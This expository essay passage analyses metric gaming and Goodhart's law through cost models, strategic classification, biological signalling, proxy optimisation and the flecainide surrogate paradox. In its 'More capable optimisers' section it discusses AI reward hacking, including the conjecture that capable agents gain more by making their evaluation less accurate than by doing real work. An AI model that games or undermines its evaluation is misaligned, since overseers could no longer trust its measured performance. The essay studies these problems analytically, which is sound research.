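He could also swap the thermometer for one that reads three degrees high, or bribe the inspector. Strictly speaking these are bypasses too, but they call for different defences, so they need a fourth condition. The difficulty of a match trick depends on what the inspector measures and where, while how hard it is to swap the thermometer depends on who has access to it. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, lists "non-corruptibility" among the properties of a good metric and asks who can change the data, including administrators as well as participants. For example, a school that marks its own pupils' exams and publishes the averages can change the data it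 is judged on.

Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people might game a metric before introducing it. This is an easy way to look for violations of the second and fourth conditions, but it finds only the tricks the designers can think of. Software developers have the same worry about tests, which *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes as "a symptom of good code, not a cause of it".

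### Valid tests can be easy to game

Psychologists have argued over something close to the first condition. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. They offered this as a simpler alternative to theories of validity that focus on correlations and the meaning of scores. By their definition, a reasonable algebra exam is a valid test of algebra, but the number of books at home is not, however well it correlates with algebra ability.

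McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, applies the definition to physical instruments. A device measures a quantity if the quantity exists and causes the physical features that people read off it. The first condition is easy to overlook. A company may reward "leadership" or "quality" without having settled whether the word refers to one thing. If it doesn't, there is no single quantity that could cause the metric.

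A metric can be valid in this sense and still be gamed. The thermometer over the match correctly shows the temperature at its bulb, but the inspector is wrong to infer the temperature of the flat from it. Borsboom and colleagues' definition concerns what produces variation in the results, and it doesn't rule out an interested party producing that variation by other means.

Manheim cites Borsboom and colleagues for the claim that a valid metric needs a causal relationship with its goal, and then warns against rewarding metrics that "correlate with but do not cause" the goal. In the definition he cites, causation runs the other way, from the attribute to the result. An exam score meets that definition because the student's knowledge causes it, but his warning would still apply because the score doesn't cause the knowledge.

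His example is a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking them. The pupils then ask questions that get in the way of learning. Perhaps curiosity causes both questions and learning, or good questions help pupils learn. Either way, a pointless question takes a pupil almost no effort and earns the same mark as a good one, so the scheme fails the second condition.

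### A model with two routes

A small model makes the role of cost more exact. All its numbers are invented. Let the rise in the metric be

$$M = T + G,$$

where $T$ is now the rise in the target that the optimiser brings about and $G$ is the amount added through a bypass. The honest route costs $c_T T^2/2$ and the bypass costs $c_G G^2/2$, so each further point by either route costs more than the one before. If a point of the metric is worth 1 to the optimiser, it will maximise

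$$T + G - \frac{c_T T^2}{2} - \frac{c_G G^2}{2}.$$

It should continue along each route until the next point costs as much as it is worth. That happens when $c_T T = 1$ and $c_G G = 1$, so $T = 1/c_T$ and $G = 1/c_G$. The genuine share of the gain is

$$\frac{T}{T+G} = \frac{c_G}{c_T + c_G}.$$

| | $c_T$ | $c_G$ | Rise in target | Bypass | Rise in metric | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
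| Expensive bypass | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 90% |
| Cheap bypass | 1 | 1/9 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10% |

The target rises by 1 in both rows. Because the effort needed for one route doesn't depend on how much the other is used, an easy bypass inflates the metric without reducing honest work. A school that only wants its pupils to learn loses nothing, but a university that uses the score to measure their learning will overestimate the second group's progress by a factor of ten.

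Inflation does not necessarily spoil comparisons either. Suppose one pupil has $c_T = 1$ and another finds algebra harder and has $c_T = 2$. If the bypass is equally easy for both, with a coefficient of 1/9, their metrics rise by 10 and 9.5, so the pupil who learned more still ranks higher. But if the bypass is slightly easier for the second pupil, with a coefficient of 1/10, her metric rises by 10.5 and she overtakes the first. When people differ in how easily they can cheat, the ranking partly reflects that difference.

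The result also depends on how the reward works, because some metrics are rewarded only at a pass mark. A pupil who needs exactly 10 more points, and is determined to get them, will look for the combination of learning and bypassing that takes the least effort. The share of points she gains by learning is the same as before, but the total is now fixed, so she learns 9 points' worth of algebra when bypassing is hard and only 1 when it is easy. With a pass mark, bypassing replaces learning even though the effort each takes is separate.

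Replacement is more drastic when both routes draw on one budget of effort with constant returns. Suppose a pupil has ten free hours, and each hour of study adds 4 points to both her knowledge and her score. If an hour of memorising old answers adds 3 points to her score, she maximises her score by studying for all ten hours, which raises both her knowledge and her score by 40 points. If it adds 5, she maximises her score by memorising for all ten hours, which raises her score by 50 points but adds nothing to her knowledge. The school then sees a better result than before, even though she has stopped learning.

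In most real cases, bypassing the target and improving it probably draw partly on the same resources. A pupil who buys a stolen exam paper spends money and keeps her evenings free, while one who memorises old answers uses evenings when she could have studied. It therefore helps to consider which resources a bypass uses, as well as how much.

### More capable optimisers

A more capable optimiser can do more with the same effort, which the model represents as lower costs. If greater ability halves both costs in the first row of the table, the target rises by 2 and the bypass adds 0.22. The genuine share stays at 90 per cent because it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If ability instead lowers $c_T$ from 1 to 1/2 and $c_G$ from 9 to 1/10, the target again rises by 2, but the bypass adds 10 and the genuine share drops to 17 per cent.

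There is some reason to expect the second pattern, because much of the difficulty of a bypass can lie in finding it. A pupil can't take advantage of an exam that reuses old questions until she notices that it does. After that, the bypass takes almost no effort, and she can tell her friends about it. Learning algebra doesn't get easier in the same way, since each pupil has to start from the beginning. An AI system that searches more widely than its developers did may find bypasses that they believed were unavailable.

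But ability can also remove the motive to game a metric. For example, a pupil who already knows the algebra gets full marks without cheating. The motive remains if the tasks are still hard for the optimiser, and people tend to give more capable optimisers harder tasks.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conjecture that beyond some level of resources, an agent gains more by putting extra effort into undermining its evaluation than into ordinary work. They adapt a model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which an agent divides limited effort among several aspects of its work and neglects those that the evaluator doesn't measure. In their version, the agent can also make the evaluation less accurate by producing work that is hard to assess, without touching the evaluator's code. An agent with few resources gains more from ordinary work,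 but the returns to that work diminish as resources grow. Over a certain range, a more capable agent could therefore serve its operator worse than a less capable one.

This remains unproven. Wang and Huang say that a complete proof must show that the net benefit of manipulation changes monotonically, which they have only partly checked. They also assume that an evaluator covers less of an agent's work as the agent becomes more capable. That is plausible if the evaluator stays the same, but a developer could use stronger systems as evaluators too.

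In their model, unlike the two-route model, the agent may also care to some extent about what its operator wants. Suppose the pupil with ten free hours values a point of knowledge as much as a point on her score. An hour of study is now worth 8 to her and an hour of memorising is worth 5, so she studies for all ten hours, although memorising would give her a higher score. An optimiser that cares somewhat about the target can therefore keep working towards it, even when there is a bypass that would take all the effort of an optimiser that cares only about the metric.

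### Honest signals in biology

Biologists similarly ask why a peahen should trust a peacock's appearance when every peacock would gain from looking fit. One answer is that some signals are indices, which no animal can fake because they depend physically on the quality in question. For example, an animal that scratches a tree as high as it can reach reveals its size, since a smaller one could not reach as high. An index comes close to satisfying the second premise in its strict form.

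Amotz Zahavi's Handicap Principle is the best-known explanation for why signals that an animal could fake stay honest. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* recounts the principle that an honest signal has to be a burden to produce, so that only high-quality individuals can bear it. On this view, a peacock's train is trustworthy because it burdens the peacock. The idea was controversial until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model supporting it.

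Later models have weakened the principle. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* presents a model in which animals that send stable, honest signals lose nothing by it or even benefit. Grafen's own later work also allows for this. In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018), signals stay honest because low-quality animals would lose by faking them, and honest animals may lose very little.

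In their model, each male bird has a tail length that would suit him best if no female were watching, and this length increases with his quality. The slope of that relationship, $\beta$, determines how hard it is to fake quality. If a male grows the tail that would suit a male one unit better than himself, it differs from his own best length by $\beta$. With the scale of the fitness penalty set to 1, this multiplies his fitness by $e^{-\beta^2/2}$, before counting any gain from fooling females. He loses 86 per cent of his fitness if $\beta = 2$, but only 12 per cent if $\beta = 0.5$.

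When faking is easy, honest males grow tails longer than the ones that suit them best, to distinguish themselves from weaker males. With the same scaling, and with the strength of female preference also set to 1, the excess for high-quality males approaches $1/\beta$, which is half a unit in the first case and two units in the second. The signal is honest at equilibrium in both cases, but it burdens the birds much more in the second.

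The same applies to exams. Making an exam longer or more unpleasant burdens honest and dishonest pupils alike and does little to make it more reliable. A new problem that is quick for someone who understands algebra but very slow for someone who has memorised answers mainly makes faking harder. The analogy is limited because a bird's quality is fixed in these models, so the bird can only reveal or misrepresent it, whereas a pupil can respond to an exam by learning.

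### When faking and learning affect each other's cost

So far each route has taken its own effort, or the two have competed for the same hours. Work on one can also make the other easier. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a classifier uses only a downstream feature and still causes people to improve.

Their model is a chain. A feature $X$ causes the target $Y$, which causes a second feature $Z$:

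$$X := U_X,\qquad Y := X + U_Y,\qquad Z := Y + U_Z.$$

For an applicant to a software company, $X$ could be hours of practice, $Y$ her skill and $Z$ the quality of a portfolio of her code. The classifier looks only at the portfolio, so take $f(z) = z$. She can change $X$ by $a_x$ and $Z$ by $a_z$, at a joint cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(C_{11}a_x^2 + 2C_{12}a_x a_z + C_{22}a_z^2\right).$$

The middle term links the two changes. If $C_{12}$ is negative, making both together costs less than making them separately.

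She maximises $a_z$ minus this cost. Setting the derivative for each change to zero gives

$$C_{11}a_x + C_{12}a_z = 0,\qquad C_{12}a_x + C_{22}a_z = 1.$$

The first equation gives $a_x = -C_{12}a_z/C_{11}$. Substituting this into the second gives $a_z = C_{11}/(C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2)$. Miller and colleagues fix the expression in brackets, the determinant of the cost matrix, at 1. The solution is therefore

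$$a_z = C_{11},\qquad a_x = -C_{12}.$$

Since $Y$ rises one for one with $X$, the improvement $I(f)$ is $-C_{12}$.

Suppose $C_{11} = 1$, $C_{22} = 1.25$ and $C_{12} = -0.5$. The determinant is $1.25 - 0.25 = 1$, as required. The applicant raises $Z$ by 1 and $X$ by 0.5, and her skill goes up by 0.5. She practises because it makes a good-looking portfolio easier to produce. Raising $Z$ by 1 without practice would cost her 0.625, while doing both costs 0.5.

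With $C_{11} = C_{22} = 1$ and $C_{12} = 0$, the link disappears. She still raises $Z$ by 1, but $X$ and her skill do not change. If $C_{12}$ is $+0.5$ and the other two numbers are 1 and 1.25 again, polishing the portfolio interferes with practice and her skill falls by 0.5. The causal diagram and the classifier are the same in all three cases.

The example assumes that the applicant sets $Z$ directly, so the calculation leaves out any improvement in the portfolio that comes from practice raising her skill. This assumption fits someone who submits another person's code, but it poorly describes someone who practises, writes better code as a result and then tidies it up.

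Yan and colleagues model the second kind of behaviour. They use the term "soft intervention" for when a person adds to a feature while its normal causes still affect it. The applicant with $C_{11} = C_{22} = 1$ and $C_{12} = 0$ then maximises $a_x + a_z$ minus her costs, because practice now improves the portfolio by raising skill. She chooses $a_x = a_z = 1$, so her skill rises by 1, whereas in Miller and colleagues' version it doesn't improve. This is the two-route model with equal costs.

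Yan and colleagues use their own chain, in which the downstream feature is $\alpha$ times the target plus noise. A person can change a cause of the target by $a_1$ and add $a_2$ directly to the downstream feature, with a fixed limit on $a_1^2 + a_2^2$. The person raises the metric most by choosing $a_1/a_2 = \alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 3, then 90 per cent of the gain in the metric comes through the target, and with a limit of 1 the target rises by 0.95 out of a possible 1. If $\alpha$ is 1/3, that share is 10 per cent and the target rises by 0.32. When a metric responds strongly to the target, raising it through the target takes less effort per point, which has the same effect as making the downstream feature harder to change directly.

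They also prove that for some versions of the chain, any scoring rule that predicts the target accurately produces almost no improvement, while for others, a rule that uses only the downstream feature predicts accurately and produces nearly all the possible improvement. Recommendation letters may belong to the second group, since an applicant cannot easily change a letter except by impressing the person who writes it. The GRE, a graduate admissions test, is a less clear case because a mathematics course raises both reasoning and the score, but practising test sections may raise only the score.

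Yan and colleagues assume that people know the causal diagram and take it into account. A student who doesn't know that mathematics courses improve research ability won't take them for that reason, even if they are her easiest way to get a better letter. A school that wants pupils to respond to its exam by learning may have to show them how to learn, as well as make cheating difficult.

### Noise without a bypass

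Luck complicates the argument even when nobody can cheat. The argument assumes an action that leaves luck unchanged, but two pupils differ in luck, so a school that chooses between them using the metric selects partly for luck.

If target and error are independent, normally distributed and have averages of zero, the expected target for a case with metric $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(U)}\,m.$$

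When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, as it was for the algebra pupils, so the expected target is 2 when the metric is 4.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* extends the calculation to cases where the target and error have a covariance $c$. If the target has variance $a$ and the error has variance $b$, the fraction becomes $(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, a metric of 4 implies an expected target of 2.67 when $c$ is 0, 2.5 when $c$ is 0.5, and 3 when $c$ is −0.5. High scores therefore deserve less trust if examiners give strong pupils the benefit of the doubt, and more trust if lucky guesses mostly help weak pupils.

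This work calls the normal case "benign". As selection becomes stricter, the correlation between metric and target among the selected cases falls towards zero, but the expected target keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation falls very slowly. A school that found no correlation between exam scores and later success among its few admitted pupils could easily conclude that the exam was useless, even though it had helped the school choose those pupils well.

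Errors with heavier tails can make stricter selection useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 with an exponentially distributed error, for which large values are more common than under a normal distribution. If the average error is 0.1, their formula gives an expected target of 0.90 for the top tenth of cases by metric, and the same for the top thousandth and the top millionth. Beyond the top tenth, a higher metric reflects only a larger error.

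With a power-law error, whose tail is heavier still, the expected target first rises with stricter selection and then falls. In the limit it returns to 0.5, the value for a case picked at random, because an extreme metric nearly always comes from an extreme error, and extreme errors are about as likely for bad cases as for good ones. For a bounded target and errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be. If the correlation between metric and target is 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent would need a correlation of 0.99995. These limits don't apply to normal errors, or when the target has the heavier tail.

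Heavy tails can do more harm when the error depends on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the target, but its tail is heaviest where the target is lowest. Selecting hard enough on the metric then makes the expected target fall without limit. In the later paper's example, the expected target shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$ as the threshold $m$ rises, where a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. A lighter tail makes the expected target fall faster, the opposite of what the independent case suggests, because large errors in this example occur mainly when the target is small, and a lighter tail strengthens that connection.

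A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests how such errors could arise in practice. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what she has already seen. The metric estimates her satisfaction correctly except that it underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the metric and her true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true satisfaction any candidate achieved was 56,539, but the candidate that scored highest on the metric achieved only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that an example this simple is not compelling evidence about real systems.

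Noise can also become a bypass. Suppose luck on an exam has a standard deviation of 10 points, and a pupil may sit the exam ten times and report her best score. If her luck is normal and independent each time, she gains about 15 points on average without learning anything. The school can prevent this by averaging the ten scores, which also reduces the noise.

Rare large errors are harder to deal with, because an ordinary check is likely to miss them. The faulty marking software inflates the mark on one paper in a thousand, so a teacher who re-marks 300 papers chosen at random has about a three in four chance of finding no inflated marks.

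## Metrics that are causes of the target

A school that distrusts its exams could reward hours of study instead. A pupil can raise her exam score without learning algebra, but if she really does study for longer, she should learn more algebra, even if she only wants the reward. Upstream metrics like study time therefore seem to avoid the problem of bypasses, but increasing one cause doesn't always increase the target.

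### Two meanings of "causal"

Researchers in strategic classification also favour "causal" metrics, but by this they mean metrics that cause the target. If the target is knowledge, they count hours of study as causal but not exam scores. The argument for causal proxies uses the word in the opposite direction, and calls exam scores causal because knowledge causes them. A theorem from strategic classification in favour of causal features therefore applies to metrics like hours of study, and is not evidence for using exam scores.

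In the hiring example of Miller and colleagues, open-source contributions are a causal feature only if writing public code builds skill. Suppose every job applicant adds 50 contributions to improve their classification. If each contribution raises the applicant's skill by 0.1 points, the average improvement $I(f)$ is 5 points. If contributions only reflect skill, and nobody practises in order to make them, $I(f)$ is zero.

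### Designing incentives requires causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who could always design good incentives could also determine the direction of causation. They imagine a program that solves every incentive problem. The user gives it data on people's features and on the quality she wants to improve, along with the cost to people of changing each feature. The program returns a rule with $I(f)$ above zero, or reports that none exists.

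Suppose the user knows that an arrow links contributions and skill, but not its direction. She names skill as the quality to improve and specifies that people can change their contributions freely, but that any other change is too hard to be worthwhile. If contributions cause skill, some change in contributions raises average skill, so the program has to return a rule. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions doesn't affect skill, so the program has to report failure. Each run settles the direction of one arrow, so a diagram with 20 arrows takes 20 runs. Correlations alone usually can't settle an arrow's direction, so no program could do all this without further causal information.

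The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average of its effect. This is usually reasonable, but it fails in cases such as a fair bet, where the stake affects how much a gambler wins or loses but not her average winnings.

Miller and colleagues add that these are "not hardness results per se", since experiments can still reveal causal structure. The software company could pay a random half of its trainees to contribute to public projects and then test everyone's skill. It also doesn't need the whole diagram to find one rule that works, because the theorem applies to a method that works for every quality and every set of costs, and a company might just guess right about open-source work.

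Miller and colleagues prove a similar result about costs. Several earlier models assumed that an action costs more the more it improves the target, and costs nothing if it doesn't improve it. Anyone who could write down such costs could also work out the arrows in the causal graph, because the actions with zero cost would be the ones that don't improve the target. So a school has to know which actions are honest work and which are bypasses before it can compare their costs.

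### Accuracy after people adapt

Banks and employers usually want accurate predictions as well as improvement. In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) separate features that cause the outcome from "correlative" features, which only correlate with the outcome's hidden causes. For a bank predicting who will repay a loan, income might be causal and education correlative, because a wealthy background both leads to more education and helps people repay.

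Suppose the bank uses only income, and income is independent of the hidden causes. When applicants find ways to earn more, the number of applicants at each income changes, but the share who repay at each income does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The bank's old estimates remain correct, although the bank may have few records for incomes that used to be rare. If the bank instead uses only education, an applicant who takes an extra course is no more likely to repay than before. Applicants at the higher levels of education then repay less often than those in the old records did.

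Independence from the hidden causes is a strong condition. Keen pupils may study longer and also learn more from each hour. If a reward persuades reluctant pupils to study ten hours a week, they will probably learn less than the pupils who used to choose ten hours, so the school's estimates will be too high.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested their method, which estimates how outcomes will change when people change their features, on credit card fraud data with simulated responses to the classifier. It reached 87.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.4 per cent for a method that expects people to adapt but assumes that outcomes stay fixed, and 66.7 per cent for ordinary training. Part of the gain came from improved outcomes, as the share of people with a good outcome rose by about 12 percentage points. But people's welfare, measured as the average benefit from predictions minus the cost of adapting,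 was lower, at −0.65 compared with 0.25 under ordinary training.

None of this shows that hours of study are a better metric than exam scores, because exam scores are an effect of knowledge and Horowitz and Rosenfeld's model contains no effects of the target. Its correlative features are common-cause metrics. Yan and colleagues, whose model does include effects, prove that when every available feature is upstream of the target and there are no hidden common causes, the rule that predicts best also produces the most improvement. Adding a downstream feature, such as an exam score, can make these two aims conflict. The score improves prediction because it reflects unrecorded causes of knowledge, but pupils may then work on the score alone. The conflict is small if the recorded causes already explain nearly all the differences in knowledge.

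### When adaptation removes every error

A bank that uses only causal features can sometimes end up making no mistakes. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* for a model with causal features, a hidden variable that also affects the outcome, and "spurious" features that correlate with the outcome only through the hidden variable.

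Suppose an applicant repays a loan if her income plus help from her family comes to at least 30,000 a year. The help is either nothing or 10,000, and the bank can't see which. Applicants who earn less than 20,000 never repay, and those who earn at least 30,000 always do. Between those incomes, repayment depends on the family's help. Góis and colleagues call this range the ambiguous region.

The bank announces that it will lend only to people who earn at least 30,000. If nobody can raise their income, the bank wrongly refuses everyone with family help who earns between 20,000 and 30,000. If people can raise their incomes by up to 6,000, those who earn 24,000 or more reach the threshold and repay, so the bank wrongly refuses only people with family help who earn between 20,000 and 24,000. If people can raise their incomes by 10,000, nobody is left between 20,000 and the threshold, so everyone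 who gets a loan repays it and everyone who is refused would have defaulted. Larger increases do no harm, because they only bring more people up to an income at which they repay. If the bank also counted education in an applicant's favor, some applicants would take a course, get the loan and default.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The causal features and the hidden variable fully determine the outcome.
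- The outcome score changes continuously with each causal feature and never gets worse as the feature moves in its helpful direction.
- Some limited change in the causal features is enough to secure a good outcome for anyone in the ambiguous region, whatever her hidden circumstances.
- The cost of adapting is a standard measure of the distance between a person's old and new features.

If some applicants had hidden debts of unlimited size, no income threshold would be safe. Góis and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that the region must be bounded and that people must have the means to leave it.

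The bank also achieves its perfect record partly by making customers worse off. An applicant who earns 22,000 and has family help would have repaid anyway, but she must now earn another 8,000 to get the loan. Góis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, people lose in the short term when an institution starts to anticipate how they will adapt. They may gain in the long term if a loan they can't repay would harm them enough, because the stricter rule stops them from taking it.

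When chance also affects the outcome, errors remain, and dropping the spurious features discards useful information. A bank that ignores education, for example, loses what it still indicates about an applicant's background. Góis and colleagues measure the effect of this loss with cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a model gives lower probability to what actually happens. The added penalty cannot exceed the entropy of the hidden variable, which is at most 0.69 if that variable has two possible values.

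A model that uses education has no such limit. If it has learned that graduates repay 99 per cent of the time, the penalty when a graduate defaults is 4.6. At 99.9999 per cent, it is 13.8. Applicants who obtain degrees only to get loans can make such cases common. But this compares worst cases. If few people adapt, a bank that ignores education loses accuracy and gains little. In simulations by Góis and colleagues, the best rule gave the spurious feature less weight the more people could adapt. Horowitz and Rosenfeld likewise found that retraining on causal features alone improved accuracy over time, but by much less than their method, which also uses correlative features.

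### Learning the causes from people's responses

To use only causal features, the bank has to know which ones they are. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) show in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* that people's attempts to raise their scores can help it find out. In their example, school grades and the make of car that parents drive to the visit day both predict success in a university's records, but only grades have a causal link to it. If the university gives weight to cars, families rent expensive ones, the correlation weakens, and next year's formula gives cars less weight. If it gives weight to grades, applicants work harder at school and then do better at university, so the formula keeps its emphasis on grades.

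In the simplest version, the two features have the same value for every past applicant, $x_1 = x_2$, and success equals $x_1$. Any formula $\alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2$ then fits the records perfectly. If some applicants later raise $x_2$ by $\Delta$ without changing $x_1$, the formula overestimates their success by $(1-\alpha)\Delta$, so only $\alpha = 1$ fits the new data.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that a learner who regularly refits a linear formula to all the data so far will recover the true weight of every feature that enough people have changed. The weights of features that nobody changes stay uncertain, and the learner can get stuck. Suppose one feature has a true weight of 1 and another a true weight of 2, but the first formula gives more weight to the weaker one. Everyone works on that feature, so the learner gets no data on the effect of changing the stronger one. If the learner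 always chooses the smallest weights that fit, it gives the stronger feature a weight of zero, and nobody ever has a reason to work on it. Bechavod and colleagues solve this by giving large weights to combinations of features that the data have not yet covered.

Yan and colleagues take a more direct approach and reward one feature at a time. Under certain conditions on how hard it is for people to change their features, this reveals the whole causal diagram in as many rounds as there are features. Either way, the institution rewards features that may not matter in some rounds, and a bank may not want to make loans that way.

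The changes also have to be real. An applicant who forges her grades does no better at university, so her data look just like those of an applicant who rented a car, which doesn't improve performance either. If forgery is common, the university could conclude that grades have no effect on success and drop one of its few useful features.

### False records and diminishing returns

Upstream metrics are generally vulnerable to forgery because an institution rewards a record of the cause, which is itself an effect of the cause. A school that rewards study time, for example, may rely on a log that each pupil fills in. Although study time is upstream of knowledge, the log is downstream of study time, and a pupil can write "two hours" after an evening of television. The four conditions for a downstream metric therefore apply to the log. An upstream metric is most useful when the cause is easier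 to observe than the target, as when pupils study in a supervised library.

Honest records don't guarantee success either, because more of a cause doesn't always produce more of its effect. In the invented example of the algebra pupils, each hour of study adds 4 points of knowledge, however many hours came before it. A real pupil who already studies 40 hours a week would probably gain little from another hour, and might be too tired to learn anything the next day. The school can't learn from its survey where this happens if no pupil in it studied that long.

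Horowitz and Rosenfeld altered one causal feature in data on spam so that increasing it helped within the range of the original data but did harm beyond that range. The method that assumes fixed outcomes relied on this feature and so encouraged people to increase it. As a result, 7.2 per cent of cases went from a good outcome to a bad one. The method's accuracy was 91.2 per cent if outcomes were assumed fixed, but its true accuracy was 84.0 per cent. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's own method, which kept learning from the changed cases, discouraged people from increasing the feature and reached 92.7 per cent.

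### Rewarding one cause at the expense of others

Knowledge has many causes, and a pupil has limited time. If the school rewards hours of study, she may study more by sleeping less, even though sleep also helps her learn. Each extra hour of study may still teach her something, but she can end up learning less overall.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies this problem in a general model. The state of the world is a list of features, all of which contribute to its true value. Each feature has a lower bound, and resources are too limited for all of them to be high at once. The proxy increases with some of the features and omits the rest. Their first theorem is that if optimisation of the proxy settles at some state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. Otherwise the optimiser could reduce one of those features and use the freed resources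 to increase the proxy.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates the model with two goods, such as happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. The true value is $x + y$, neither good can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

$$2^x + 2^y \leq 20.$$

Suppose the world starts at (3, 3) and an optimiser maximises happiness alone. One path it could take is this:

| Step | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
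|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spend all unused resources on happiness | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Cut beauty to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Cut beauty to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Cut beauty to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Happiness always contributes to the true value, and at first the proxy works well. On this path the value nearly reaches its maximum of 6.64, where both goods are at about 3.32. After that, each equal gain in happiness uses up more beauty than the last. An optimiser that counts only happiness will still take the final step, which gains 0.08 of happiness and loses one unit of beauty.

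Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a general condition for harm, which Neth calls Compactness. It holds if, for every level of true value, the states that reach at least that level within the resource limit form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the lower bounds on features. Under this condition, optimising the proxy can push the true value below any level if the lower bound of some omitted feature is low enough. For example, if beauty could fall to −10, maximising happiness would leave a true value of about −5.68.

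Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lower bound may not be low. If the world starts at (2, 2) and beauty cannot fall below zero, maximising happiness raises the true value from 4 to 4.25, so it helps even though Compactness holds. The condition is too strong because it excludes every measure of true value that has a floor. Neth converts $x + y$ to a scale from 0 to 1 that ranks all states in the same order. Maximising the proxy still leads to the same bad state, but Compactness no longer holds.

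He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every optimal feasible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum, in which case maximising the proxy cannot lead to the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the current one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). A pupil who sleeps well and studies moderately therefore has more to lose from a reward for study than one who does little of either.

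Rewarding a single cause can also be safe. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is $x + y \leq 5$ and the true value is $x + 2y$. An optimiser that maximises $y$ alone ends at (0, 5), where the true value is 10, the highest possible. Each unit of $y$ uses the same resources as a unit of $x$ but adds twice as much true value, so nothing is lost when $y$ replaces $x$.

Neth's theorems describe where optimisation ends but don't cover how soon the damage starts. He suggests stopping when things get worse and then building a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether the true value is rising or falling, which is easier than measuring it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy repeatedly so that it tracks the features to which true value is most and least sensitive. But Neth points out that anyone who could measure those sensitivities would hardly need a proxy.

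### The surrogate paradox

An action that improves an upstream metric can also affect the target by another path. A well-known example from medicine is the surrogate paradox. A surrogate is an outcome that doctors can measure early or cheaply and use to judge a treatment's effect on the outcome that matters. In the paradox, patients with a better surrogate tend to do better, and a treatment improves the surrogate, but the treatment harms patients.

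A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, which can lead to extra beats. According to the standard account in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. Drugs that suppressed extra beats therefore seemed to remove a cause of sudden death.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether they did. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of the drugs, and only patients whose extra beats decreased went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. The drug had therefore already improved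 the surrogate in every patient assigned to it.

The organisers stopped the trial of two drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. NEJM Journal Watch reports the total deaths in each group, which divide by cause as follows:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| From arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
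| From other causes | 3 | 5 |

The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90 per cent on the drugs and 95 per cent on placebo. A follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early because more patients died on the drug.

The drugs probably affected survival through a second causal path. They block sodium channels, which help carry the heart's electrical signal, so they act on the whole heart as well as on the extra beats. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, but more often fatal. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to scar tissue and poor blood supply left by the heart attack. This would mean that the drugs made damaged hearts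 less able to survive such episodes.

A simple equation separates the two paths. Let $s$ be the number of extra beats that a drug suppresses, $b$ the risk of death that each of those beats adds, and $d$ the risk that the drug adds in other ways. Then

$$\text{change in risk} = d - bs.$$

In the trial, this came to about 4.8 percentage points over ten months. We can't work out $b$ or $d$ separately from this figure. Perhaps extra beats cause some deaths, and the drugs' other effects outweighed the benefit of suppressing those beats. Or perhaps $b$ is zero and extra beats are only a sign of a damaged heart, which would make them a common-cause metric. The doctors could not have told these cases apart by checking that the drugs suppressed extra beats.

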